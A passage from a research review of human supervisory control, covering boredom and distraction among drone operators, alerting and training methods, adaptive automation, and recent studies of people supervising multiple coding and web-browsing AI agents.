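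The runner-up checked his vehicles 42 times an hour, or about every 86 seconds. That was evidently often enough for vehicles that needed almost an hour to cross the map.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), which appears to analyse the same experiment, concludes that operators can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. MIT News went further and reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment can't support that claim because it had no comparison group without access to distractions.

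If anything, people who concentrated more did slightly better (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.056). The top eight performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, close to the 44% average for everyone, and two of them were distracted for about 70%. The total time an operator looks away may matter less than how long they look away each time. This idea fits the concept of neglect time, but Hart arrived at it by examining the top performers afterwards, and much of the evidence comes from a single episode in which one man argued about politics.

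### Reminding people to look back

In a 2012 follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to produce the runner-up's habit in other people. Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session, they heard chimes through wireless headphones at a rate that rose and fell in a regular wave. The other session had no chimes.

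The chimes made no significant difference to the students' scores or to how they divided their attention. Average scores were lower with the chimes. The students concentrated for 64% of the time and were distracted for only 12%, so the chimes had little distraction to prevent. Some students said the chimes confused them by prompting them to pay attention when they were already working on the mission.

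Mkrtchyan and colleagues nevertheless think alerts can help people who are distracted for long stretches. They base this on the most distracted student, who was distracted for 31% of the session with chimes. He was the only student whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He also scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them.

But his own score was lower with the chimes than without. He looks better by comparison only because the others' average also fell, and the chimes may have caused that fall. His session with chimes was also his first, so practice may have helped him in the second. At the 5% threshold the researchers used, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of nine people would show a significant correlation by luck alone. The benefit for distracted operators is therefore a reasonable guess that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

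### Why one setting doesn't suit everyone

In Hart's experiment, the least distracted person ignored the mission 7% of the time and the most distracted 79%. A chime on a fixed schedule would sound equally often for both. For someone already watching, every chime is a false alarm, and people who get false alarms learn to respond more slowly.

A better reminder would depend on what the operator is doing, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest. For example, if a system can safely wait two minutes, software could sound a chime every 90 seconds until the operator looks at it, restarting the count after each look. Someone who looked back every 86 seconds would never hear the chime, while someone absorbed in a laptop who ignored it would hear it 40 times an hour. The software would need an eye tracker or some other way to detect attention.

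Questionnaires have so far given employers little help in choosing people who don't get bored. The best and worst performers among the nine students had the same score for proneness to boredom. Wohleber et al. found no more links between personality and performance than chance would produce. Students who felt more distressed let more images expire unexamined, but they reported their distress after the session, so doing badly may have caused it.

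Kelley and colleagues tested two other remedies on the soldiers' second day. One group had the extra task of steering a drone's camera to keep it on a target, and another had five minutes of bright blue-green light before each two-hour block. Neither remedy had a clear effect. Technical failures left two of the three groups with only five people each, so the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. Another possible remedy is to hand tasks back to operators to keep them engaged.

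### Practising different priorities

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that no amount of training can eliminate lapses of attention, and that employers shouldn't rely on it to do so. Training might still teach operators to divide their attention more sensibly. In variable-priority training, learners do several tasks at once but change which one they emphasise. A trainee supervisor might concentrate on finding targets in one session and on answering requests in the next, while doing both each time. This is meant to teach them how much attention each task needs and what happens when they neglect it.

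Much of the research uses *Space Fortress*, a game that psychologists designed in the 1980s to study how people learn complex skills. Players steer a ship, shoot at a fortress, deal with mines and watch a stream of symbols for a chance of a bonus. They must also remember three letters that distinguish hostile mines from friendly ones. The game gives separate scores for points, steering, speed and so on, so researchers can easily change which one players focus on.

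*The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* describes one version of the method. Learners started and ended each session with three games in which they weighted every part equally. In between, they played the whole game while trying to improve particular scores, and in the first five sessions they also practised parts of the game separately. A comparison group weighted every part equally throughout. The training method affected how well intelligence predicted a learner's gains, which is another reason to doubt that one programme will suit everyone.

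Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, tested whether practicing a computer game helped cadets in the Israeli Air Force flight school fly better. Some cadets learned the game's specific skills, and others had training meant to improve their general ability to cope with its demands. Cadets who played the game flew significantly better afterwards than those who didn't.

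This is unusually strong evidence of transfer, meaning that gains from the trained task carry over to another one, because the researchers measured performance in real aircraft. But the comparison was with cadets who hadn't played the game, so it shows that the game as a whole helped without establishing that changing priorities was the reason.

Later experiments have tested that part more directly, with mixed results. *Identifying training modalities to improve multitasking in older adults* cites work by Bherer and colleagues in which people classified letters and tones at the same time. Those who practised with changing priorities improved no more than those who practised with fixed ones, though both groups improved more than people with no training. The studies that did find an advantage for changing priorities used more complex, self-paced tasks. Supervising several systems is more like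 those tasks, so training with changing priorities may help operators more than the letter-and-tone results suggest.

Varied practice can also look less effective than it is. In *Enhancing task-demands disrupts learning but enhances transfer gains in short-term task-switching training*, people who practised with changing rules and materials improved less during training than people who repeated the same ones, but they gained more on new tasks. Letting learners decide when to switch brought no further benefit. An employer who compares courses by scores during practice might therefore drop the course that prepares operators better.

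### Trainers for drone operators

Several developers have built these ideas into training software for drone crews. TIER1 Performance's *Focusing Attention on What Matters Most* describes ATTICUS, a simulator for US Navy drone operators with six tasks spread over several displays. The simulator highlights the display that needs attention and afterwards gives feedback on how the trainee scanned the displays, set priorities and handled interruptions. Instructors can set it to give more help when a trainee does badly. These details come from the developer, whose description includes no measurements of what trainees learn.

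*Development of Attentional Skills Training for Operators of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar prototype, designed from an analysis of what operators have to look at and decide. *Implementation and Evaluations of Visual Scaffolding to Support Attentional Management Training* (Sebok, Kreischer and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of visual scaffolding, on-screen help that supports novices while they develop the skill. An important test of such a tool is how well people scan once the help is gone, because highlights can improve scores simply by showing trainees where to look. Adaptive Immersion Technologies has proposed a trainer that would adjust task priorities and fade its cues as people improve, but the proposal is not evidence that the trainer works.

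These trainers mostly teach people to manage a heavy load. SkySpotter, by contrast, is meant to help drone operators stay alert on long watches. *Moving Vigilance Out of the Laboratory* (Daly, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) describes its design and reviews the research behind it. In an earlier game about finding roadside bombs, players who received feedback on their hits, misses and false alarms found more targets and responded faster than those who received none. The benefit may come partly from motivation, because Mackworth found that even false feedback improved performance.

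### From the trainer to the shift

Feedback training seems to carry over only to tasks of the same kind. Daly and colleagues cite experiments on two kinds of task, comparing two things on a screen and comparing one thing with a remembered standard. Practice at either kind helped only with other tasks of that kind. A trainee who learns to spot the odd vehicle in a group may therefore be no better at noticing that a drone is flying lower than usual.

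The same problem limits what we can learn about supervision from *Space Fortress*. A cadet flying a plane and a person playing the game both steer continuously and always have something to do, so skill in one plausibly helps with the other. But an operator whose drones fly themselves needs to stay ready through long periods when nothing happens, and a constantly busy game gives no practice at that.

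Even the four-hour experiments probably make people look more attentive than they would be at work. Participants knew when the session would end, were on camera and could win a prize. The students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' experiment concentrated for only 58% of their second session, against an average of 64% over both, and several said they no longer needed to watch so closely. Familiarity had this effect after a single session, but drone operators may work eight-hour shifts for years. Real failures may also be far rarer than one an hour, and missing a target in a simulation harms nobody.

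A more convincing test would randomly assign working operators to different kinds of training and follow them for months. Supervisors could plant occasional harmless faults during ordinary shifts and record how long each operator took to notice. Because each operator would encounter only a few faults, the study would need far more than nine people.

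## Experiments on moving tasks between operator and automation

Complacency, like boredom, is a reason to hand tasks back to an operator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well 40 people caught the failures of an automated monitor in a PC flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation dealt with system faults. The automation missed the same share of faults throughout for some people, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady automation caught far fewer of the faults it missed than the others did.

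*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments behind this finding. It had 24 participants. Sixteen times in every 10-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. The steady automation corrected 14 of these faults for half of its group and 9 for the other half, while the variable automation alternated between 14 and 9. The operator had 10 seconds to catch each fault the automation missed.

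After the fourth block, people with the variable automation caught more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the group with steady automation continued to catch few. The automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes. The steady group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

In the steady group, people whose automation always missed 7 of the 16 faults had the most reason to check the gauges, yet the share of those missed faults they caught did not differ significantly from the share caught by people whose automation missed 2. People using the variable automation, which missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, caught a larger share than either. So people in the steady group weren't simply matching how often they checked to how reliable their automation was. This fits the definition of complacency well, although the researchers counted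 the faults people missed and did not record where they looked.

When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see the faults, so the misses came from having other tasks to do, which is always the case for an operator supervising several systems.

These experiments used simulated automation that, like the automation in the experiments below, was much simpler than today's. It also failed far more often than most employers would accept, so the results can't show how quickly people stop checking a system that fails once a month. Nobody would make automation unreliable just to keep its operators alert, but a designer can vary whether the operator or the automation does a task, which is one aim of adaptive automation.

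### How the software decides

In adaptive automation, software repeatedly measures something, decides whether the operator needs more or less to do, and moves a task accordingly. For someone supervising four AI agents, it might detect that two questions have waited more than ten minutes and pass routine file changes to an automated check. Once the queue has been empty for a while, it could return that task to the person.

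| Trigger | What the software responds to | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors, missed changes or slow responses | It acts late, and a few events give an unreliable score |
| Brain, eye or heart signals | Signs of strain or inattention | Different measures can disagree |
| Events | Something that happens in the mission | The designer may not have foreseen the event |
| The operator's request | A choice to hand over or take back a task | Choosing takes attention, and people may misjudge their own state |

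Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, point out that a trigger based on performance acts only after the operator has started to do badly. It also needs actions to score, and an operator whose systems run themselves may take none for an hour. When there are few events, chance strongly affects the score. If the software offers help to anyone who notices fewer than two of four changes, a person who notices half of all changes on average will be offered help 31% of the time.

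Brain and eye signals can be measured continuously, so they might reveal trouble before performance drops. But Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* that different measures of mental workload can disagree and that decades of research have produced inconsistent findings.

Event triggers don't require measuring the operator. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when the pilot begins a particular attack manoeuvre. The drawback is that the software gives the same help whether or not the pilot is coping.

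Operators could instead ask for help themselves, but they would have to do so when they have the least attention to spare. Hinss and colleagues also doubt that people can judge their own mental state accurately.

Whatever triggers the switch, the software can react to its own effects. Suppose an operator notices 40% of changes alone and 60% with help, and the software turns the help on when the score is below 50% and off when it is above. The software will turn the help on, measure a good score, turn it off, measure a bad score, and turn it on again. The operator has to adjust to a different job each time. Separate thresholds, such as on below 50% and off above 70%, would stop this, but this operator would never get the task back.

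*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments by US Air Force researchers with simulated drones. The software changed how much of an image-analysis task it did itself, depending on how well people performed five kinds of task. People did better than with a fixed level of automation, but the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. The researchers think this happened because the automation improved people's scores, which made the threshold for lowering the level harder to meet. When they made that threshold easier to meet, people spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

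A low score also doesn't show whether the software should take a task from the operator or give them one. An operator may miss changes because there is too much to do, or because so little is happening that their mind has wandered. Taking work away should help in the first case but would probably make the second worse. Researchers have tested moving tasks in both directions, usually when they already knew which problem to expect.

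### Taking a task from a busy operator

In a 2009 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues took work away from 16 people who each supervised one drone and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. Participants identified targets that the drone found, told the ground vehicle what to do when it stopped, answered radio calls, and watched a map for icons that moved.

In a preliminary experiment, 16 other people noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened as the ground vehicle's status bar flashed to show that the vehicle needed help. An alert about one system can therefore make people miss a change in another.

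Halfway through a mission, the software could take over identifying the targets. It never did so in the manual condition and always did so in the static condition. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. The first two rows below cover the second half of the mission:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
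| Correct answers about the situation | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both static and adaptive automation clearly helped. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static automation for icon moves and workload, but not for answers about the situation.

That extra benefit is puzzling, because the two conditions were almost identical in practice. The software took over in every adaptive mission with the harder radio task, and in all but 4 of the 32 with the easier one. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people got the same help as in the static condition, at the same point and for the same length of time. Even if detection had risen from 0% to 100% in the other four missions, the average would have risen by only about six percentage points, and the actual difference was 15. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as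 chance.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for having software take over a task when the operator is busy, but it only weakly supports waiting until the operator performs poorly. It also can't show how ready operators were to take the task back, because the software kept control of the task until the mission ended.

Some adaptive control stations change only what the operator sees. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) had 30 people supervise six simulated drones and look for targets in 170 photographs, each available for a limited time. The adaptive station used an eye tracker and the time remaining to highlight the drone that most needed attention. It also showed countdowns and turned parts of the display red when time was short.

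People finished each search about 8% faster with the adaptive station, in 2.93 seconds instead of 3.20, and their success rate rose from 88.4% to 90.4%. Their pupils were also slightly smaller, which suggests less mental effort. But participants rated the colour changes the most useful feature and the highlighted drone much less useful, so much of the gain may have come from a clearer display rather than from tracking the operator. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone used the ordinary station first according to the paper's description of the procedure, although its results section describes the order as random.

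### Handing a task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly giving people back an automated task improves their monitoring of the automation. Over three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel while automation handled an engine-monitoring task. The software temporarily returned the engine task to them, either at a time set by a model of when people tend to monitor badly or in response to their performance. Both methods improved their monitoring of the automation. The model-based method needs no live measurement of the operator, so a planned turn at the task may be a simple way to reduce complacency.

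Taking a task back from automation could cause trouble if people have lost track of it. In one experiment from the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with another multitask flight simulation. Eighteen people did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, had one task automated for 10 minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They went through this sequence four times, while six others had no automation.

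Automating one task generally helped people with the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people took the task back, but each group had only six people, so they could easily have missed a small one.

The same people noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in the automated task, depending on the task. They could therefore resume steering or managing fuel without having closely followed what the automation did. That may be enough when the current gauge readings show what to do next. Someone who takes over an AI agent's half-finished program needs to know what has already happened, so the smooth return in this experiment is weak evidence that they would take over smoothly.

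Di Flumeri and colleagues used brain signals to decide when to return work to 14 professional air traffic controllers. Each controller supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions, while automation did almost everything. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, scalp electrodes recorded the controller's brain activity, and every five minutes software assessed whether the controller had been vigilant enough.

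If vigilance had mostly been low, the controller had to accept arriving aircraft manually and resolve conflicts that the automation would otherwise have handled. The software also highlighted aircraft the controller had neglected and prompted the controller with questions about the traffic. When vigilance recovered, the automation resumed this work.

Di Flumeri and colleagues found that the controllers' vigilance, as measured by the researchers' index, fell 49.9% over the session with fixed automation and 21.4% over the session with adaptive automation. The controllers spent 60% of the time in a state of low vigilance with fixed automation and 39% with adaptive automation. Workload ratings were slightly higher with adaptive automation (43 against 38), but the difference wasn't significant.

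The index that controlled the automation was also the main measure of success. The researchers had calibrated it on 15 minutes of quiet monitoring, treating each controller's first five minutes as vigilant and the last five as not. They also asked two questions during the first five minutes, so the index may partly detect whether a person is busy, and a controller who has just received more work will look busier. Eye tracking provides some separate support, because controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session (p = 0.045).

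The experiment didn't measure how well the controllers did their job, because the highest level of automation left them almost nothing to do, so it can't show that they would have handled an emergency better. The software also reacted slowly. If a controller's attention lapsed just after one of its decisions, the next would come almost five minutes later. That may be soon enough to counter a gradual decline in attention, but not to prevent a missed conflict.

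### Whether the trigger matters

Any change of task might make people more alert, whatever triggers it. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should have compared their controller with one that switched at random.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a similar comparison with 24 people and simulated drones. For one group, the software changed the automation of the image task according to performance; for the other, it did so over time, at a rate taken from an earlier experiment. The first group had significantly more changes, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

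An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest advantage for the performance trigger. Still, the result fits earlier findings that people keep checking automation when its reliability varies, and that a planned return to manual control improves monitoring. An employer could reasonably try a regular rotation of tasks first and add sensors only if sensors do better than the rotation. Operators also know when the next change is coming if the rotation is regular.

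Another of the drone experiments compared the performance trigger with letting people set the level of automation themselves. People who chose for themselves were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display but took slightly longer to analyse images. Making the choice seems to have kept them involved but also to have taken some time.

Their choices also depended on personality. Highly extraverted people chose management by exception, the highest level, and less extraverted people chose management by consent. So an operator's request is an imperfect sign of how much help that person needs.

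Moving tasks back and forth can also leave people unsure who is doing what. In related experiments, people first assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They finished each step faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. If that is right, software should move closely related tasks together and show clearly whether the person or the automation is doing each one.

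### Consent against exception

Many systems avoid moving tasks back and forth by keeping one rule for who acts. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested three such rules on people supervising one, two or four simulated drones: manual control, management by consent and management by exception. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent gave clearly better performance than either of the others. This was probably because the automation did most of the work while people still had a reason to look at each decision.

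That advantage may shrink when requests come often. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* tested three rates at which automation proposed new plans to a person supervising several different vehicles. Porat and colleagues report that rapid replanning could cause a high workload and make the whole system perform worse. A slightly better plan isn't worth proposing if reading it distracts the operator from something more important.

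Greater automation doesn't necessarily save the operator time. In one experiment Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people took longer to plan routes when the automation did more, because they stopped to verify its imperfect suggestions. In another, people with highly automated routing appeared to become complacent and missed an error that followed a series of good routes. Operators can therefore lose time if they distrust such a tool, or miss errors if they trust it too much. Showing the reasons for a suggestion might reduce both problems, if people can check the reasons faster than they can redo the work.

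### Commands for a whole team

An operator can also save attention by commanding several robots at once. Researchers call such a command a play, as in team sports. For example, the operator might tell three robots to search a building and let them divide the floors among themselves. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, contrast this with attending to robots one after another and report four experiments with 80 people in total, mostly using simulated robots.

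In the first experiment, sixteen people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They sometimes steered it directly and sometimes set a series of points for it to follow. Without an alarm, they were slower to deal with a stopped robot when it could follow points by itself. An alarm with a sound and a flashing icon eliminated this difference. An operator who can leave a robot alone for longer is less ready to help it, but a reliable alert can compensate for this.

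In the second experiment, 23 people guided three robots to a series of goals. The researchers had predicted completion times by assuming that people would serve the robots in turn. In the most complicated maze, people did better than predicted when at least two robots needed close steering. To reduce their workload, they had devised a simple team strategy of spreading the robots out, steering whichever was near a goal and ignoring distant goals. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to zone defence in sport. A model of fan-out that assumes a fixed way of working can therefore be too pessimistic.

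In the third experiment, 11 people could use a command that sent all three of their robots to one place. They had to catch three other robots, and each catch required two robots close together. Games of Tetris interrupted them at random, and they could neither see nor control the robots while playing.

Very few people used the team command when the robots stopped after a team move. More used it when the robots automatically went on searching or following an opponent. Compared with similar automation without the team command, this version produced fewer contacts with opponents while the operator was attending to the robots, but many more while the operator was playing Tetris. People apparently spent more of their attention on planning, and their plans then worked for longer without supervision.

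Goodrich and colleagues caution that more team-level automation doesn't always improve performance. The experiment had 11 people and its versions differed in several features, so it can't isolate the effect of the team command. But it suggests that a play is most useful if the robots have something sensible to do when they finish it. The same probably applies to a group of AI agents that complete a shared instruction while their supervisor is busy.

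In the fourth experiment, 30 people chose plans for three robots that had to reach different places at coordinated times with as little danger as possible. One display was a map on which people could change a robot's route, and the software adjusted the other routes to keep the timing right. The other three displays left out the routes and showed possible arrival times, the danger to each robot, or both.

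People found the map more demanding and chose more dangerous plans with it. It was faster only when parts of the area were off limits. For a coordinated task, an operator may therefore do better to adjust the team's goals than each robot's actions.

None of the four experiments tested how well people recover when a play goes wrong. An operator who has planned a mission from arrival times and levels of danger may not know where each robot is or why it took a particular route. If one robot then needs steering by hand, the operator has to work that out first. A play can therefore save interaction time during normal work but lengthen switching time in an emergency.

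Air Force researchers designed an interface to make it easier to move tasks between a drone operator and automation. The operator can steer by hand, speak a command that starts a series of automated tasks, or use levels of control in between. Nineteen drone operators who saw a demonstration gave it encouraging ratings, according to Ruff and Calhoun. Pilots and video gamers who used a version for several drones in 90-minute sessions also found it promising but wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use.

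## Controlled studies of people supervising several AI agents

An operator can usually see quickly that a simulated drone needs help, for example from a stalled icon or an out-of-range gauge. An AI agent instead produces long text or code, in which mistakes can look like competent work. Checking whether the result is right can take much longer than noticing that it is ready.

Agents also write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people looking for the cause of a failure spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading agents' messages before they tried changing anything.

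### Catching errors that look right

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* involved only one agent at a time, but it shows how hard it can be to judge an agent's work. Thirty-six people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

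People fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the gap overstates the time needed to find a defect.

Careful checking could greatly reduce fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes between results and each result takes 5.8 minutes of the operator's time, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 20/5.8 + 1, or about 4.4. If careful checking raises the operator's time to 10.8 minutes, fan-out falls to about 2.9. Some people who seem able to run four agents may be checking too little.

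People who caught silent defects also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed them), probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that waits for a pause in typing to interrupt could therefore disturb the most careful reviewers.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

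### How experienced developers run several agents

Most of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for one. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement, although one developer sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers grouped what the developers did into five practices:

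- Planning: they broke the work into small tasks and wrote down what each agent needed to know. They often chose one main task to watch closely.
- Isolating: they kept agents from interfering with each other. Eleven split the work so that agents wouldn't change the same code.
- Logging: seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they could reread or give to the next agent.
- Observing: ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, though some of the windows were too small to show much detail.
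- Triaging: they looked for signs that an agent had finished, failed, asked a question or taken too long, and decided which one to deal with first.

Developers plan the tasks and do much of the work of isolating the agents from each other before any agent starts. This can reduce the attention they need to give later, because two agents that edit the same file can make conflicting changes. One developer found that reconciling such overlaps took longer than doing the tasks one after another. The scheduling models described earlier assume that the systems' needs are independent, which is only roughly true, and only if developers work to make it so.

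### Planning, logging and monitoring in one tool

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planning screen uses an AI model to read the tasks and the code. It marks tasks that depend on another task's result and tasks that would change the same file, then proposes which agent should do what and in which order. The default plan uses three agents, and the developer can change it.

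A run log keeps three records of each agent's activity: the full activity, a medium-length record of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows every task as done, running or next. If an agent asks a question, reports an error or stays inactive too long, its card turns yellow and blinks, with a line explaining why. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the work before marking it done.

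### What changed with the tool

In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot in a within-subjects experiment. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming jobs) in one project with the tool, and 20 minutes to complete six in another project without it. Half used the tool first. Each project had two tickets that changed the same file, two where one depended on the other, and two that stood alone. In both conditions the agents were GitHub Copilot sessions. People working without ParallelPilot could still open several sessions, ask Copilot for a plan and keep notes.

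| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of switching context instead of progressing (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
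| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences weren't significant, and the researchers didn't test the difference in how many people finished. All the other differences were significant. Tickets per minute rose 63% because people with the tool completed more tickets and took less time. Most people with the tool ran out of tickets before the 20 minutes were up, so the ticket count may understate how much more they could have done.

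The dashboard may not explain most of the rise in throughput. The peak number of agents rose by 41%, less than throughput did, so people probably organised the work better as well as running more agents at once. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Improvements in ratings of monitoring correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with output. With 16 people these correlations are rough, but they suggest that preventing conflicts may have mattered more than spotting a waiting agent sooner.

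People can also notice that an agent needs help without knowing what to tell it. With ParallelPilot, ratings of noticing rose by 2.56 points, while ratings of success in redirecting agents rose by only 0.19. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot, and three chose working without it.

The interviews suggest a reason. Some developers said that tracking agents by hand helped them remember what each one was doing. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation", and another said they thought less hard. Tedious bookkeeping can apparently maintain situation awareness, so a tool that takes over this work may leave the operator less prepared to step in.

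### How much the experiment can show

All 16 participants came from one company, and 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. The 14 developers in the earlier interviews, many of whom had built their own logs and displays, might gain less from the tool.

People also watched a five-minute video about the five practices and briefly tried ParallelPilot before using it, but received no such training before working without it. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when working without it, mainly by asking which tasks shared files or had to come first. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from knowing the practices, and teaching them to everyone at the start would have tested the software more fairly.

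Twenty minutes is too short for people to forget much. Someone returning to an agent's work after a weekend may have forgotten far more, so the experiment may underestimate the value of the log. It also can't show whether people would still read the summaries carefully after a month.

The most serious limitation is that nobody had to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, but they didn't measure how well participants verified those changes. One participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and ask fewer follow-up questions when using the tool. If that is common, some of the extra tickets could contain errors that someone has to find later. The experiment is good evidence that people can complete more work with several agents in a short session, but it doesn't show that they complete more work correctly.

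### Missed errors with three tasks running

One small study did check the results of concurrent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

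The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed this, but the cart contained only two. A dashboard that summarises agents' reports could pass on the same kind of mistake.

These numbers don't measure the harm from dividing attention, because nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison. The agent was probably worse at the aquarium task. The participants were also using the software for the first time.

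Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later had 12 people test a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy barely changed. ParallelPilot also saved time without clearly improving judgement. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display.

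People may do better if they concentrate on what the agents can't check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a lead agent and several others. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the other agents' errors. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. This is a case study, and its record presumably leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the true percentages may be lower.

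### Watching one agent while doing something else

Many more studies involve a person and one agent, with the person's own work competing for attention. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet in the background. The researchers had told the agent to put two random errors in each of three columns. People lost four times as many points for a wrong entry as they earned for a correct one, so they had a strong reason to check.

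People with an ordinary chat window left 2.51 errors on average. Adding a small window with a text summary made little difference (2.32). Sidekick's window showed a screenshot and changed colour when the agent had trouble, and it replayed the agent's recent actions when the person returned. People using it left 1.31 errors, significantly fewer than with either alternative. They didn't switch tasks significantly more often or spend significantly longer on each check, and their arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly.

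Participants gave the colours much of the credit for exposing the planted errors. But the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two isolated wrong scores may often have left it green. The replay and the marks on the cells the agent had changed most recently may have helped more. One participant said the text window's unchanging colour made everything seem fine, which is a risk with any display that shows whether an agent is active but not whether its work is correct.

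Another approach is to keep people on the same task while they wait, so they don't start a second. In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 10 of 12 daily users said they often watched an agent for errors, though this felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work, often for longer than they intended.

Pu and colleagues built a side chat that points out decisions an AI agent has made and suggests ideas to explore. In a test with 16 people, it reduced the time they spent away from the task and helped them notice gaps in their instructions. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. The study didn't test the chat with several agents, where suggestions from each could easily overwhelm the person supervising them.

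### Nobody has varied the number of agents

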